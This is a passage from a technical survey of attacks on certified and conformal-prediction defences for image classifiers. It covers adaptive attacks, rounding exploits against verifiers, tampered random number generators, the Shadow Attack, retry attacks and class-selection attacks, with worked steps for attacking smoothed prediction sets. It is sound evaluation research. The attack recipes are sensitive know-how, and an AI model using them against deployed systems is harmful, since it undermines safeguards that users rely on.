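In the RCP1 paper, the pipeline with the diffusion model took 69 seconds on one H100 graphics processor for 64,000 forward runs on CIFAR-10, and 35.5 minutes for the same number on ImageNet. At these rates, 3.2 million forward runs would take about an hour on CIFAR-10 and 30 hours on ImageNet. A backward pass usually takes about twice as long as a forward one, so 3.2 million of each would take roughly three hours on CIFAR-10 and nearly four days on ImageNet.

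An adaptive attack on VRCP–I could take longer because the attacker would have to run the verifier at every step. Jeary and colleagues report about 0.5 seconds per image for their CIFAR-10 network and 7.2 seconds for their larger CIFAR-100 network. At those speeds, attacking 1,000 images with 100 steps each would take about 14 hours on the CIFAR-10 network and 8 days on the CIFAR-100 network, not counting the time to compute gradients.

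The computation required can therefore explain why authors don't run many adaptive attacks on their largest models, but not why they leave them out on CIFAR-10, where Yan and colleagues did run SmoothAdv. The papers discuss heavy computation as a drawback of defences, not as a reason to skip attacks.

None of the evaluations in the table uses a standard attack suite for prediction sets. Someone who proposes a new classifier defence can run AutoAttack with its default settings and compare the result with published figures. An equivalent for prediction sets would be harder to build, because the right objective depends on the attacker's goal and on the defence. Removing a label from an RSCP set means raising an average score, but for a BinCP set it means pushing enough noisy copies of the input past a cut-off. Enlarging either set requires another objective.

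Researchers have no shared suite of attacks, so they choose their own attack, radius and number of steps, which makes a weak choice hard to spot. AutoAttack partly meets this need, but Bao and colleagues' results suggest that an attack that stops when the predicted class changes can miss most of the damage to set size.

**Unforeseen attacks can't be listed in advance**, because once designers have named an attack and tuned a defence against it, it is no longer unforeseen. A ball of fixed radius avoids this problem by setting a precise limit that anyone can check. Bao and colleagues criticise existing robust conformal methods because they are typically optimised for specific types of attack, which leaves them vulnerable to new ones. But their own tests use only attacks within a single ℓ∞ ball.

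Despite this difficulty, authors can still test changes that they didn't design for and that fall outside the ball. Rotating each of 1,000 pictures to 20 angles takes 20,000 runs for a method that needs one run per input, such as RCP1 or VRCP–C. That is 1/160 as many runs as the smoothed attack above, and the test requires no gradients. A more plausible reason for leaving out rotations is that the guarantee doesn't cover them, so a failure wouldn't contradict the paper's claim.

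## Does a proof make adaptive attacks unnecessary?

If a proof is sound, no adaptive attack can break the guarantee inside the certified set, however much the attacker knows about the defence and however long they search. A failed attack doesn't strengthen that guarantee. VRCP–C kept 99.5% coverage on CIFAR-10 under PGD, but this didn't support its 90% guarantee, because a stronger attack might have lowered coverage further and the proof already limited how far it could fall.

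Experience with uncertified defences supports this view. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes a defence that applied random transformations to each input. Its designers reported that this made the network much more robust, but others then broke it by applying the same transformations while computing the attack. Athalye and colleagues (2018) showed that some defences only hide the gradient, so attacks fail even though the model is as vulnerable as before. Tramèr and colleagues (2020) found that defences which had performed well at first failed against attacks aimed at their weak components.

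Cullen and colleagues describe such defences as best responses to particular attacks, so an attacker can defeat them by finding one attack that the designer did not block. A certificate rules out every successful attack within the ball, so by this argument researchers should spend their computing time on tighter bounds instead of more attacks.

The argument that a proof makes adaptive attacks unnecessary assumes that the software does what the proof describes and that the proof covers the worst case. An attack can test the first assumption. With 5,000 test images, chance typically moves measured coverage by only about 0.4 percentage points, so if an attack within the certified radius lowered a method's coverage from 90% to 85%, the proof, the code or the experiment would have to contain a mistake.

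### Rounding errors in certificates

Yan and colleagues found such a mismatch in RSCP, whose proof ignored the error in its Monte Carlo estimates. Rounding causes another mismatch, because proofs use real numbers but computers store floating-point numbers with limited digits. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) searched for adversarial examples that exist only because of this difference.

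Their simplest target was a linear classifier, which predicts a class from the sign of w·x + b. The distance from an input x to the class boundary is exactly |w·x + b|/‖w‖, so this is also the certified radius. If rounding makes the computed radius slightly too large, the ball extends past the boundary. The attack has three steps:

1. Find the direction in which the boundary is nearest.
2. Move in that direction by the computed radius.
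3. Try thousands of neighbouring floating-point values, and keep any that changes the class without exceeding the radius.

PGD would miss these points because they may lie inside the ball by a margin that shows up only in the 13th decimal place.

The attacker's distance calculation also involves rounding, so Jin and colleagues used two threat models. In the weak one, an attack counts if its distance, as computed by ordinary software, is within the radius. In the strong one, it counts only if an upper bound on the true distance is within the radius.

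For neural networks, they first found an altered image that changed the predicted class, then ran a verifier on a ball around the original image whose radius was exactly the distance to the altered one. A correct verifier would never certify this ball, because it contains the altered image.

| Target | Success, weak threat model | Success, strong threat model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random linear classifiers | about 50% | about 5% |
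| Linear classifiers of handwritten digits | up to 23.2% | up to 0.16% |
| β-CROWN, a bound-propagation verifier | 2.6% (53 of 2,078 images) | Not tested |
| Mixed-integer verifier, ordinary network | 15.8% (1,531 of 9,671 images) | Not tested |

Every figure in the table should be zero. The security problem is minor, because the altered images lie at the edge of the certified ball and an attacker with a marginally larger budget could use them without relying on rounding error. The errors are more worrying as a sign of the software's reliability, because a verifier that gives a wrong answer at the edge may have larger errors elsewhere.

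In robust conformal prediction, small errors of this kind would rarely matter. If VRCP–I's lower limit on a label's score is wrong by 0.000001, the prediction set changes only when that limit is within 0.000001 of the threshold.

Earlier attacks on verifiers needed special conditions. According to Jin and colleagues, Zombori and colleagues used specially crafted models, and Jia and Rinard adjusted the brightness of test images until they found one with a false certificate. Jin and colleagues attacked unmodified images, and the networks in the table's last row had no special constraints on their weights.

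Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius does not reliably fix the problem, because the error depends on the data and the number of operations, and it reached about 1,000 in one constructed case. Jin and colleagues instead recommend interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range that must contain the true value. When they used the lower end of the resulting range as the radius, their attack on random linear classifiers never succeeded.

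### How rounding can defeat smoothing

Jin and colleagues also report successful attacks on smoothed classifiers, but *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) shows the mechanism more clearly. The paper constructs a classifier with a certified radius of 1.26 around an input, even though another input 0.82 away gets a different class.

Randomised smoothing works because noisy copies of two nearby inputs are hard to tell apart, so a classifier that receives only noisy copies must give similar average answers for both inputs. But rounding can leave a trace of the original input in the last digits of a noisy copy, and a classifier could use that trace to give different answers.

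Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, and a pixel has the value 0.824. Adding noise of −0.823 gives 0.001, and adding −0.822 gives 0.002. No three-digit noise value added to 0.824 gives 0.00123, so a classifier can use an input of 0.00123 to rule out 0.824 as the original value. The original could easily have been 0, because adding noise of 0.00123 to 0 gives 0.00123.

Voráček and Hein's classifier checks for this by subtracting 210/255 (about 0.824) from the noisy pixel and adding it back. It outputs 1 if the result exactly equals the noisy pixel's original value, and 0 otherwise. With σ = 0.5, almost all noisy copies of 210/255 passed the check, but only 46% of the noisy copies of 0 did. The standard formula therefore certifies class 1 far beyond the point where the smoothed classifier switches to class 0.

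The trace becomes clearer as the number of pixels grows. For most pixel values, Voráček and Hein found another value at most two steps away (out of 255) such that, with σ = 1, fewer than 99% of the noisy values could have come from both. If 1,536 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image are replaced in this way, the chance that a noisy copy could have come from both the original and the altered image is below 0.99^1,536, or about 1 in 5 million.

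The construction could help a dishonest company pass a certification test. Voráček and Hein prove that a classifier can get certificates of radius 3 for 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, all correctly classified, even though each has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A company that knew the test images could combine such a classifier with an ordinary network that handles all other inputs. Voráček and Hein compare this to the diesel scandal, in which cars detected laboratory tests and reduced their emissions.

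Here the attacker is the model's builder, so a user who trusts the builder has less to fear. Voráček and Hein found that a corrected procedure gave ordinary image classifiers almost the same certificates as the flawed one. It adds practically no overhead for images, so there is little reason not to use it. RSCP+, CAS, BinCP and RCP1 depend on the same overlap between noisy copies, so a dishonest builder could presumably exploit them too.

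### Tampering with the random number generator

Smoothing also assumes that the noise is Gaussian and independent. In practice it comes from a pseudo-random number generator, a program that computes random-looking numbers from a starting value called a seed. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, considered an attacker who can tamper with the generator, for instance through a cloud service or a software library. They cite a precedent from cryptography, where the US National Security Agency got a generator with a back door into a published standard.

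The first attack replaced the Gaussian noise with noise from another distribution, such as the Laplace distribution. This distorted the certificates considerably but was fairly easy to detect. The second attack changed one bit in every 64 produced by PCG64, the default random number generator in the numerical library NumPy. A common method for turning 64 random bits into Gaussian noise uses eight bits to choose a slice of the bell curve, one to choose the sign, and the rest to pick a position within the slice. A small bias in the bits can therefore change the distribution of the noise.

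The second attack inflated or deflated certified robustness by a factor of up to 81, and NIST's randomness tests did not detect it at their default settings. A user could therefore trust a fragile model or reject a good one.

A coverage check on clean data would not expose such an attack on a smoothed conformal method either. If the altered generator supplies the noise for both calibration and test inputs, their scores are still exchangeable and clean coverage stays at 90%. But the ε/σ allowance for an attacker would no longer be valid, because its proof requires Gaussian noise.

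An attacker who knows the seed and the algorithm can reproduce all the noise without tampering with the generator. RCP1's guarantee fails if the attacker can predict the noise.

### Measuring how loose a bound is

A proof gives a lower bound on coverage under the worst attack, and coverage measured under an actual attack gives an upper bound. For VRCP–C on CIFAR-10, these bounds are 90% and 99.5%. Because VRCP–C calibrates on worst-case scores, measured coverage would be about 90% with an exact verifier and a perfect attack. The extra 9.5 points must come from a loose verifier, a weak attack or both.

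A stronger attack would help separate the two causes. If it brought coverage down to 92%, the verifier's bounds would have to be close to exact, and a better proof could shrink the sets only a little. If even the best possible attack left coverage at 99%, tighter bounds would probably make the sets much smaller.

For smoothed classifiers, the gap between the certified radius and the smallest change an attack finds can be large. In *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) tested three black-box attacks on 200 ImageNet photographs, allowing up to 2,000 queries for each. The attacks needed changes at least 30 times as large as the certified radius.

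The true safe distance may be less than 30 times the certified one, because part of the gap exists only because these attacks work poorly against noisy classifiers. All three use binary search to find the class boundary, which is unreliable when the classifier can give different answers for the same image. Maho and colleagues found that smoothing resisted the attacks better with fewer noisy copies, even though fewer copies give smaller certificates. The added randomness near the boundary disrupted the attacks, and one of them sometimes crashed. An attacker who averaged repeated answers might do better.

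A deployed smoothed classifier uses a limited number of noisy copies of each image, so its answer can vary from one run to the next. Maho and colleagues therefore define an adversarial example by the probability that it changes the classifier's answer. At a level of 80%, an altered image is adversarial if, in at least 80% of runs, the classifier gives it a different class from the one that an exact average over the noise would give the original.

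### PERCP: known attacks only

Some conformal methods are designed to guarantee less than worst-case robustness. Carlevaro, Oneto and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient and Robust Conformal Prediction under a Realistic Threat Model*, argue that worst-case guarantees protect against changes that no attacker could find in practice, because finding the worst point in a ball is NP-hard. They go too far when they also call some of these guarantees unfalsifiable, since one adversarial example inside the radius refutes a certificate, and Jin and colleagues found more than a thousand such examples.

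Their alternative, PERCP, assumes that the attacker knows the whole classifier but uses only attacks from a list that the defender also has. It works as follows:

1. List the known attacks, including their settings.
2. Run every attack on every calibration example, and keep the version that gives the true label the lowest probability.
3. Compute the threshold from the scores of these altered examples.

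If the score is one minus the probability, the proof is the same as for VRCP–C, except that it uses the worst attack on the list instead of the worst change in the ball. Coverage is therefore at least 90% for every attack on the list, even if the attacker uses a different one for each input.

Carlevaro and colleagues compared PERCP with other methods under PGD attacks, using an ℓ2 radius of 0.03 for CIFAR-10 and 0.02 for the other datasets. The table gives coverage and average set size.

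| Data | Ordinary conformal prediction | VRCP–I | PERCP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 89%, 1.75 | 99%, 4.51 | 90%, 1.67 |
| CIFAR-100 | 88%, 7.82 | 98%, 25.13 | 90%, 4.17 |
| TinyImageNet | 88%, 35.91 | 96%, 69.57 | 91%, 12.28 |

PERCP's sets are smaller than those of ordinary conformal prediction, which is odd because attacking the calibration set can only raise the threshold, and a higher threshold can't make a set smaller for the same network and score. Something else, perhaps a different network, must account for part of the difference. The coverage figures are more informative. They are close to 90% because PERCP calibrates on the attack used in the test.

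An adaptive attacker would use something that isn't on the list, such as a new loss function, more steps or a different step size. How much this matters depends on which attacks are listed. For one CIFAR-100 network at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, PERCP's sets averaged 7.6 labels when it calibrated and tested on DeepFool, which looks for the nearest class boundary, and 35 labels when it did both on PGD. A defender who had listed only DeepFool would probably have set the threshold much too low for PGD.

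Carlevaro and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest adding new attacks to the list as people discover them. Recalibration is quick and leaves the network unchanged, but it restores coverage only after someone has noticed the attack.

The proof also has a gap for the adaptive prediction set (APS) score, which it is supposed to cover. This score adds up the probabilities of all labels from the most likely down to the true one. Suppose one attack changes the wolf photograph's probabilities to 0.45 for wolf and 0.40 for husky, while another changes them to 0.46 and 0.48. The APS score is 0.45 after the first attack, because wolf is still the most likely label, and 0.48 + 0.46 = 0.94 after the second. PERCP would keep the first version because its probability for wolf is lower, even though the second has the higher score. Choosing the version with the highest score in step 2 would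 fix this.

### A game with a fixed list of attacks

In *Game-Theoretic Defenses for Robust Conformal Prediction Against Adversarial Attacks in Medical Imaging*, Luo, Bao and colleagues (2024) also use a list of attacks. They train several models, each on examples from one attack, such as FGSM or PGD. For each model, they run every listed attack on the whole calibration set, compute a threshold for each attack, and use the highest.

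They then treat the choice of model as a zero-sum game whose payoff is the average set size. The defender picks a model to reduce it, and the attacker picks an attack to increase it. In the solution, the defender may pick among several models at random, but in the experiments a single robust model was often best.

Luo and colleagues say that their method handles "unknown" attacks, but the theorem covers only attacks on the list. The attacks are unknown only in the sense that the defender doesn't know which of them the attacker will use.

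Even an attacker who stays on the list can get around this guarantee by choosing a different attack for each input. Suppose FGSM pushes the true label out of the set for 10% of inputs, and PGD does so for a different 10%. Coverage is 90% under either attack alone but 80% if the attacker picks the better one for each input. PERCP avoids this problem because it uses the worst attack for each calibration example.

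The game's attacker is also poorly informed, because the algorithm that solves the game computes attacks from the gradients of the original, undefended model. An adaptive attacker would use the gradients of the defensive model, or of all the models the defender might choose, and could maximise set size directly with an objective such as OPSA's. Adding such attacks to the game might change which model is best.

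### aPRCP: most random changes

Ghosh, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistically Robust Conformal Prediction*, replace the attacker with changes drawn at random from a stated distribution. Their method, aPRCP, uses two quantiles:

1. For each calibration example, draw many random changes within the permitted radius and compute the true label's score for each.
2. Find a value that most of these scores don't exceed.
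3. Collect these values from all the calibration examples, and choose a threshold that most of them don't exceed.

For 90% coverage, the user might ask for 95% in step 3. Step 2 then has to use 94.7%, since 95% of 94.7% is 90%. The guarantee is exact for the true quantiles, and Ghosh and colleagues analyse the error from estimating them with limited data.

An adaptive attacker would look for a change among the 5.3% that step 2 leaves out. A gradient makes such changes easy to find, even though they are hard to find by chance. On a CIFAR-10 image, a random change of length 0.25 typically moves the image only about 0.0045 in any particular direction (0.25/√3,072). An attacker can move it the full 0.25 in the most harmful direction, which is 55 times as far.

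Ghosh and colleagues show that their guarantee can also cover test noise whose distribution differs slightly from that of the calibration noise. This hardly helps against an optimised attack, because such an attack puts all its probability on a single change. Requiring 100% in step 2 would in theory cover every change in the ball. In practice, the method would use the highest score among the random draws, which may be far below the highest score an attacker could reach.

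The guarantee makes sense for accidental faults, such as sensor noise. Ghosh and colleagues want to avoid the larger, worst-case sets because they are more work for people to check.

### Attacking the calibration set on purpose

*Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) addresses the case where the attack strength is unknown. The defender attacks the calibration images at a chosen strength, and a stronger attack raises both the threshold and the coverage.

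As in Bao and colleagues' tests, coverage stays on target if the test attack is the same as the calibration attack. A weaker test attack leaves coverage above the target, and a stronger one pushes it below. Qian and Xing therefore promise coverage within a band, for example 88% to 92%, instead of above a minimum, and calculate the range of test attack strengths for which this holds. The range is wider if the user accepts a wider band, and narrower if the model's probabilities change sharply with the input. Increasing the calibration strength shifts the range towards stronger attacks.

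The experiments used only FGSM attacks, with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 or 16/255 for calibration and a radius up to 6/255 smaller or larger for testing. Qian and Xing say that their results don't depend on the specific attack, but two attacks with the same radius can have very different effects. An adaptive attacker could keep the radius at 8/255 and use PGD instead. The test scores would then probably be higher than the calibration scores, and coverage would fall even though the radii matched.

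### Certificates as a guide for attackers

Publishing a certificate can also help an attacker. Cullen and colleagues found in 2024 that certificates can guide a search for adversarial examples. In their position paper, they draw on this finding and conclude that only people with trusted access to a model should see its certificates.

Suppose a service returns a certified radius along with each prediction. For the wolf photograph it returns "wolf" and 0.64. The attacker now knows that no change smaller than 0.64 can succeed, so they start by changing the image by 0.64 in a promising direction. They submit the new image, read its radius and move again. The radius usually shrinks as they approach the boundary, so they can use it to check whether they are going the right way.

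The certificate still helps the attacker after the altered image has crossed the decision boundary. If that image is labelled "husky" with a certified radius of 0.2, every image within 0.2 of it is also labelled "husky". The attacker can therefore move it almost 0.2 back towards the original photograph and keep the wrong label, which makes the change harder to notice.

None of this breaks the certificate, because every successful image still lies outside the original ball. The attacker just finds such an image with fewer queries or a smaller change. A white-box attacker gains little from publication, since they can compute the certificates themselves.

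The safe radii in Massena and colleagues' coverage audit carry a similar risk. An attacker who saw the radius for every image could target the images whose true label is easiest to remove from the prediction set. Publishing only the resulting coverage curve does not reveal which images these are.

### Building an adaptive attack on a smoothed prediction set

To test a smoothed conformal method properly, an attacker has to target the quantity that decides whether the true label stays in the set. An attack on RSCP+ or BinCP could proceed as follows:

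1. **Copy the whole system.** This includes the score, the threshold, the noise level σ, the number of noisy copies and the robust correction.
2. **Choose a loss that matches the decision rule.** For RSCP+, this is the true label's average score. For BinCP, it is the share of noisy copies whose score exceeds the cut-off. A share changes in jumps, so the attacker replaces each copy's pass or fail with a sigmoid, which gives a useful gradient near the cut-off.
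3. **Average the gradient over noise.** Proceed as in SmoothAdv, but with the loss from step 2, and draw fresh noisy copies each time the image moves.
4. **Repeat from several random starting points.** A single search can get stuck at a point that is only locally bad. Keep the image with the worst average result.
5. **Test the final image as the defender would.** Use new noise and the same number of copies as the real system.

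The general form of step 3 is called expectation over transformation. The gradient from one noisy copy is very erratic, but averaging the gradients from 32 independent copies reduces the random error by a factor of √32, or about 5.7.

Step 5 needs new noise because the attacker's search can overfit an image to the particular copies it used. The number of copies also matters, because an average over 10,000 varies much less than one over 32. If the attacker tests with too few copies, an image may cross the cut-off by luck and seem to defeat a system that would resist it. If the real system uses few copies, testing with many would hide failures that its users would see.

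It also helps to attack the system with its noise fixed, which removes the randomness that can make an attack fail for uninteresting reasons. Lucas and colleagues did this for a smoothed classifier and found that PGD succeeded about equally often with fixed and fresh noise once the classifier used around five noisy copies. They conclude that the robustness came from combining many answers, not from the attacker's uncertainty about the noise.

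The result was less clear for DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model. Accuracy under attack was 88% with fresh noise, 83% when the defence alternated between two noise patterns, and 67% with one fixed pattern. The attack may have overfit to the fixed pattern, or fresh noise may have hidden some weaknesses. RCP1's largest experiments used a similar denoising step, so the same check would be useful there.

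### Retrying the same input

When a defence draws fresh noise for each query, an attacker can also submit the same image repeatedly until the system makes a mistake. Lucas and colleagues call this the "Nag Factor", and it requires no gradients.

If an image fails with probability q on each independent draw of noise, the chance of at least one failure in N draws is 1 − (1 − q)^N. For q = 10% and ten draws, this is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

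| Failure rate per try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |

Lucas and colleagues tested whether repeated tries make a smoothed classifier less accurate. They computed the base classifier's answers for 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped them into votes. Accuracy fell as the number of tries grew when the classifier drew fresh noise for every prediction, but not when it used a fixed seed, because the same image then always got the same answer. The difference appeared at every vote size they tested, including the 100 copies the original method uses for prediction.

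RCP1 is especially vulnerable to repeated attempts because it uses a single noisy copy. Its 90% guarantee under attack is an average over inputs and noise for one attempt. If 10% of inputs always fail and the rest never do, coverage stays at 90% after ten attempts. If every input fails on 10% of attempts, the true label stays in all ten sets for only 35% of inputs. Both cases satisfy the guarantee, and 35% is the lowest figure compatible with it.

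Lucas and colleagues recommend making defences deterministic where possible. This works for a classifier that combines many noisy copies of the image, but RCP1 loses its guarantee if the attacker knows the fixed noise. A compromise would be to derive the noise from the image and a secret key, so that identical submissions always get the same answer. But changing one pixel by a single step would produce new noise and give the attacker another chance, so the defender would also have to limit the number of attempts.

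## What happens when the attack falls outside the certified set?

Attackers don't have to stay inside the certified set. They can spread the change differently over the pixels, rotate or recolour the picture, or leave every picture unaltered and choose which ones to submit. They can also poison the training data, which a guarantee that covers only test inputs doesn't address.

### Changing the norm

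Suppose a CIFAR-10 image, with its 3,072 values, has an ℓ2 certificate of radius 0.5, and an attacker working in the ℓ∞ norm may change every value by up to t. If all the values change by t, the ℓ2 length of the change is

√(3,072 × t²) ≈ 55.4t.

The certificate covers this change only if 55.4t is at most 0.5, so t can be at most 0.0090, or about 2.3/255. A common test for classifiers allows t up to 8/255, or about 0.0314. To cover every such change, the ℓ2 radius would have to be 55.4 × 0.0314, or about 1.74.

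A perturbation that changes up to 254 of the 3,072 values by 8/255, and leaves the rest unchanged, stays inside the smaller ball because its length is at most 0.5. But an attack such as PGD usually changes most values by the full 8/255, so its perturbation ends up well outside.

Cullen and colleagues give the general rule. For an input with d values, an ℓp certificate of radius r covers every ℓq change of size up to

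r × min(1, d^(1/q − 1/p)),

where 1/∞ counts as 0. With p = 2 and q = ∞, the factor is 1/√d, as above. If q is smaller than p, the factor is 1, so the ℓ2 certificate of 0.5 also covers ℓ1 changes up to 0.5. In the other direction, an ℓ∞ certificate of 8/255 covers ℓ2 changes only up to 0.031, because an attacker could put the whole change into one value.

The mismatch between an ℓ2 certificate and an ℓ∞ attack grows with the size of the image. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers changes of only 0.33/255 to every value at once, and covering 8/255 would take a radius of about 12.2. These limits mark the largest ℓ∞ ball that is sure to fit inside the certified ℓ2 ball, and there may be no successful attack just outside them.

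For robust prediction sets, the conversion can require more calibration data than is available. RCP1, which uses one noisy copy, would have to calibrate at Φ(1.28 + 1.74/σ) to keep 90% coverage at a radius of 1.74. With σ = 0.5, this leaves an error rate of about one in a million, so the user would need more than a million calibration images, while CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images in total. With σ = 1, about 800 would be enough, but the classifier would have to work on much noisier images, which usually makes the sets larger.

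### Rotations, patches and colour

Chen and Liu describe an evasion attack as any transformation that keeps the altered input similar to the original. Examples include adding a small perturbation and rotating, shifting or recolouring an image. They also list attacks on physical objects, including altered stop signs, eyeglasses, T-shirts and facial makeup.

Changes such as brightening an image or adding a patch can be large in every norm without confusing a person. Brightening a CIFAR-10 image by 10/255 gives an ℓ2 change of 2.2. A five-by-five-pixel patch contains 75 values, so turning it from black to white gives an ℓ2 change of √75, or about 8.7. An ℓ2 certificate of 0.5 covers such a patch only if it is nearly transparent, with an average change of at most 15/255 per value.

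Certificates exist for several of these attacks. A rotation changes thousands of pixel values, but the attacker controls only the angle. A verifier can therefore compute the range of values each pixel takes over an interval of angles and pass these ranges through the network. Balunović and colleagues published a method of this kind in 2019, and Mohapatra and colleagues extended verification to hue, saturation, brightness and contrast in 2020.

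Levine and Feizi (2020) used the same vote-counting idea against patches as against poisoning. Suppose a classifier casts one vote for each of 32 vertical bands of a CIFAR-10 image. Each band is four pixels wide, and one starts at every column, wrapping around the edge where necessary. A patch five pixels wide touches at most eight bands. It can turn at most eight votes for the leading class into votes for the runner-up, so a lead of more than 16 votes is safe whatever the patch looks like.

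These certificates transfer poorly to other kinds of change. The patch certificate covers any change inside the patch, but slightly brightening the whole image alters all 32 bands and could change every vote. A certificate for rotations up to 10 degrees doesn't cover a rotation of 11 degrees or any amount of blur.

Two separate certificates don't protect against both attacks together. Suppose a picture has one certificate for rotations up to 10 degrees and another for ℓ2 changes up to 0.5. An attacker rotates it by 8 degrees and then adds noise with an ℓ2 norm of 0.3. The rotated picture keeps its class, but the ℓ2 certificate applies only to the original picture, and the rotated one may lie much closer to a class boundary. To cover the combined attack, the defender would have to certify every rotated version against noise.

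Conformal methods can use any such certificate that limits how far a label's score can move. Zargarbashi and colleagues define robust coverage for any perturbation set and say that extending it is simple. The coverage proof is simple to extend, but the user still has to bound the score, which is the hard part.

Changes outside the usual norms may also be irreversible, which is a problem for methods that compute their bound at test time. Such a method starts from the altered input, and its bound has to cover the clean one. With an ℓ2 ball it does so automatically, because distance is the same in both directions. But adding more snow can't remove the snow an attacker has painted over a photograph, so a bound that only allows for more snow would not cover the clean photograph. Methods that compute worst-case scores during calibration, such as VRCP–C, avoid the problem because they start from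 clean examples.

### Spoofed certificates

An attacker who moves the input outside the ball can also obtain a certificate for the wrong answer. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) introduced the Shadow Attack in *Breaking certified defenses*. The attack searches for an altered image that resembles the original, gets a wrong label and has a large certified radius.

The attack doesn't limit the norm of the change. Instead, it subtracts three penalties from the attacker's objective:

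- one for large changes to the average of each colour channel;
- one for differences between neighbouring pixels, which keeps the change smooth;
- one for differences between the red, green and blue changes, so that the image mostly gets lighter or darker without changing hue.

To attack a smoothed classifier, the attacker picks a wrong class and adjusts the image so that the network assigns that class to as many noisy copies of it as possible. The experiments used 400 noisy copies and 300 steps. On CIFAR-10, the attack tried every wrong class and kept the best result. In one ImageNet example, the classifier labelled an altered image of a black swan as "hook" with a large certified radius.

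If the original image has a correct certificate of radius 0.47 and the altered image has a certificate of radius 0.65 for another class, the two balls can't overlap, because the classifier assigns each image only one class. The altered image must therefore be at least 1.12 from the original. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, that distance is about 5/255 per value, which is easy to hide in a smooth change of brightness.

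The table gives the average certified radius for unmodified images and for images altered by the Shadow Attack.

| Data | σ | Unmodified images | Altered images, wrong class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
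| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that the altered images have larger radii on average. Their figures support this on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet the radii were clearly smaller at the two higher noise levels. This may be because, to save computing time, the attack on ImageNet tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes.

They also attacked CROWN-IBP, a training method that uses bound propagation to certify robustness to ℓ∞ changes. The attack optimised the bound as well as the wrong label. For small networks at a radius of 8/255, about 33% of altered images got a certificate for a wrong class, compared with 28% of unmodified images that got one for the right class. The result for small networks at 2/255 is uncertain because the paper's table implies a success rate of 46%, but the text gives roughly 15%.

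These results are consistent with the certificates, but they rule out using a large radius as evidence that nobody has tampered with the image. Cullen and colleagues note that certified adversarial examples may tend to have smaller radii because they often lie near a class boundary, but they call this a heuristic without theoretical backing. The ImageNet figures at higher noise fit the heuristic, but the CIFAR-10 figures show the opposite, so a user who rejected CIFAR-10 images with small radii would have rejected more genuine images than altered ones.

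Later work has tended to cite the attack instead of replicating it. In a version revised after the attack appeared, *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) describes it as technically outside the adversarial model but realistic. An independent replication on ImageNet with all the wrong classes would show whether the smaller radii there come from the shortcut or from the data.

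Prediction sets are probably open to the same trick. If the network confidently classifies nearly all noisy copies of the swan as a hook, the average probability of "swan" is close to zero, and a smoothed method could return {hook}. The user would see a small set, which normally indicates that a picture is easy to classify.

### Choosing inputs instead of altering them

Because coverage is an average over inputs, an attacker can lower it without changing a pixel.

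Suppose ten classes are equally common, and coverage is 99% on nine of them and 9% on the tenth. Average coverage is (9 × 99% + 9%)/10 = 90%, so a 90% guarantee on average coverage holds. An attacker who submits only pictures from the tenth class reduces coverage to 9%.

A certificate against altered inputs doesn't address this attack, since every picture is unaltered. The attack instead breaks exchangeability by drawing the test inputs from one class, while the calibration set contains all ten. Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge among their limitations that an attacker may target only a subset of labels.

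Average coverage of 90% limits how low coverage can fall in a large group of inputs, but not in a small one. At most 10% of all inputs can be missed, so a group that makes up a share w of the inputs has coverage of at least 1 − 0.1/w. This lower bound is 80% for a group containing half the inputs, 50% for a fifth and zero for a tenth.

**Class-conditional conformal prediction** fixes the problem in this example. The user sorts the calibration set by class and computes a separate threshold for each. To decide whether to include "wolf" in the prediction set, the method compares the label's score with the threshold from the wolf pictures alone. The ordinary ranking argument then applies within each class, so every class has at least 90% coverage, and an attacker can't reduce that coverage by changing the mix of classes.

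If altering an input can raise any score by at most M, adding M to each class's threshold keeps the method's 90% coverage for every class under attack.

Setting a separate threshold for each class requires more calibration data and can make the prediction sets larger. Each class needs at least nine calibration examples for a 90% threshold, so ImageNet's 1,000 classes need at least 9,000, and many more for stable thresholds. In the example, the tenth class's threshold would have to rise until the sets contained the true label for 90% of that class's examples, which would also add the label to many sets where it doesn't belong. Lu and colleagues set thresholds by group instead of by class. Zargarbashi and colleagues point out that equal coverage across groups can still leave some groups with larger sets than others.

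An attacker can also choose which examples of a class to submit. If wolves photographed at night have poor coverage, the attacker can avoid a guarantee for wolves in general by submitting only those photographs. The user could add a group for night photographs, but this approach works only for differences that somebody has thought of and labelled.

### Bounded distribution shift

Another repair is to limit how far the test inputs as a whole can differ from the calibration data, without naming groups. The simplest version limits how much more often any kind of input can appear. If no input is more than k times as common in the test data as in the calibration data, misses can become at most k times as common too. Leaving aside rounding, this gives:

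| Limit k | Lowest coverage of ordinary 90% sets | Calibration level that keeps 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 80% | 95% |
| 5 | 50% | 98% |
| 10 | 0% | 99% |

If an attacker submits inputs from only one of ten equally common classes, those inputs become ten times as common as they were in calibration. This can raise the miss rate at most tenfold, so calibrating for 99% coverage would keep coverage at 90% or higher.

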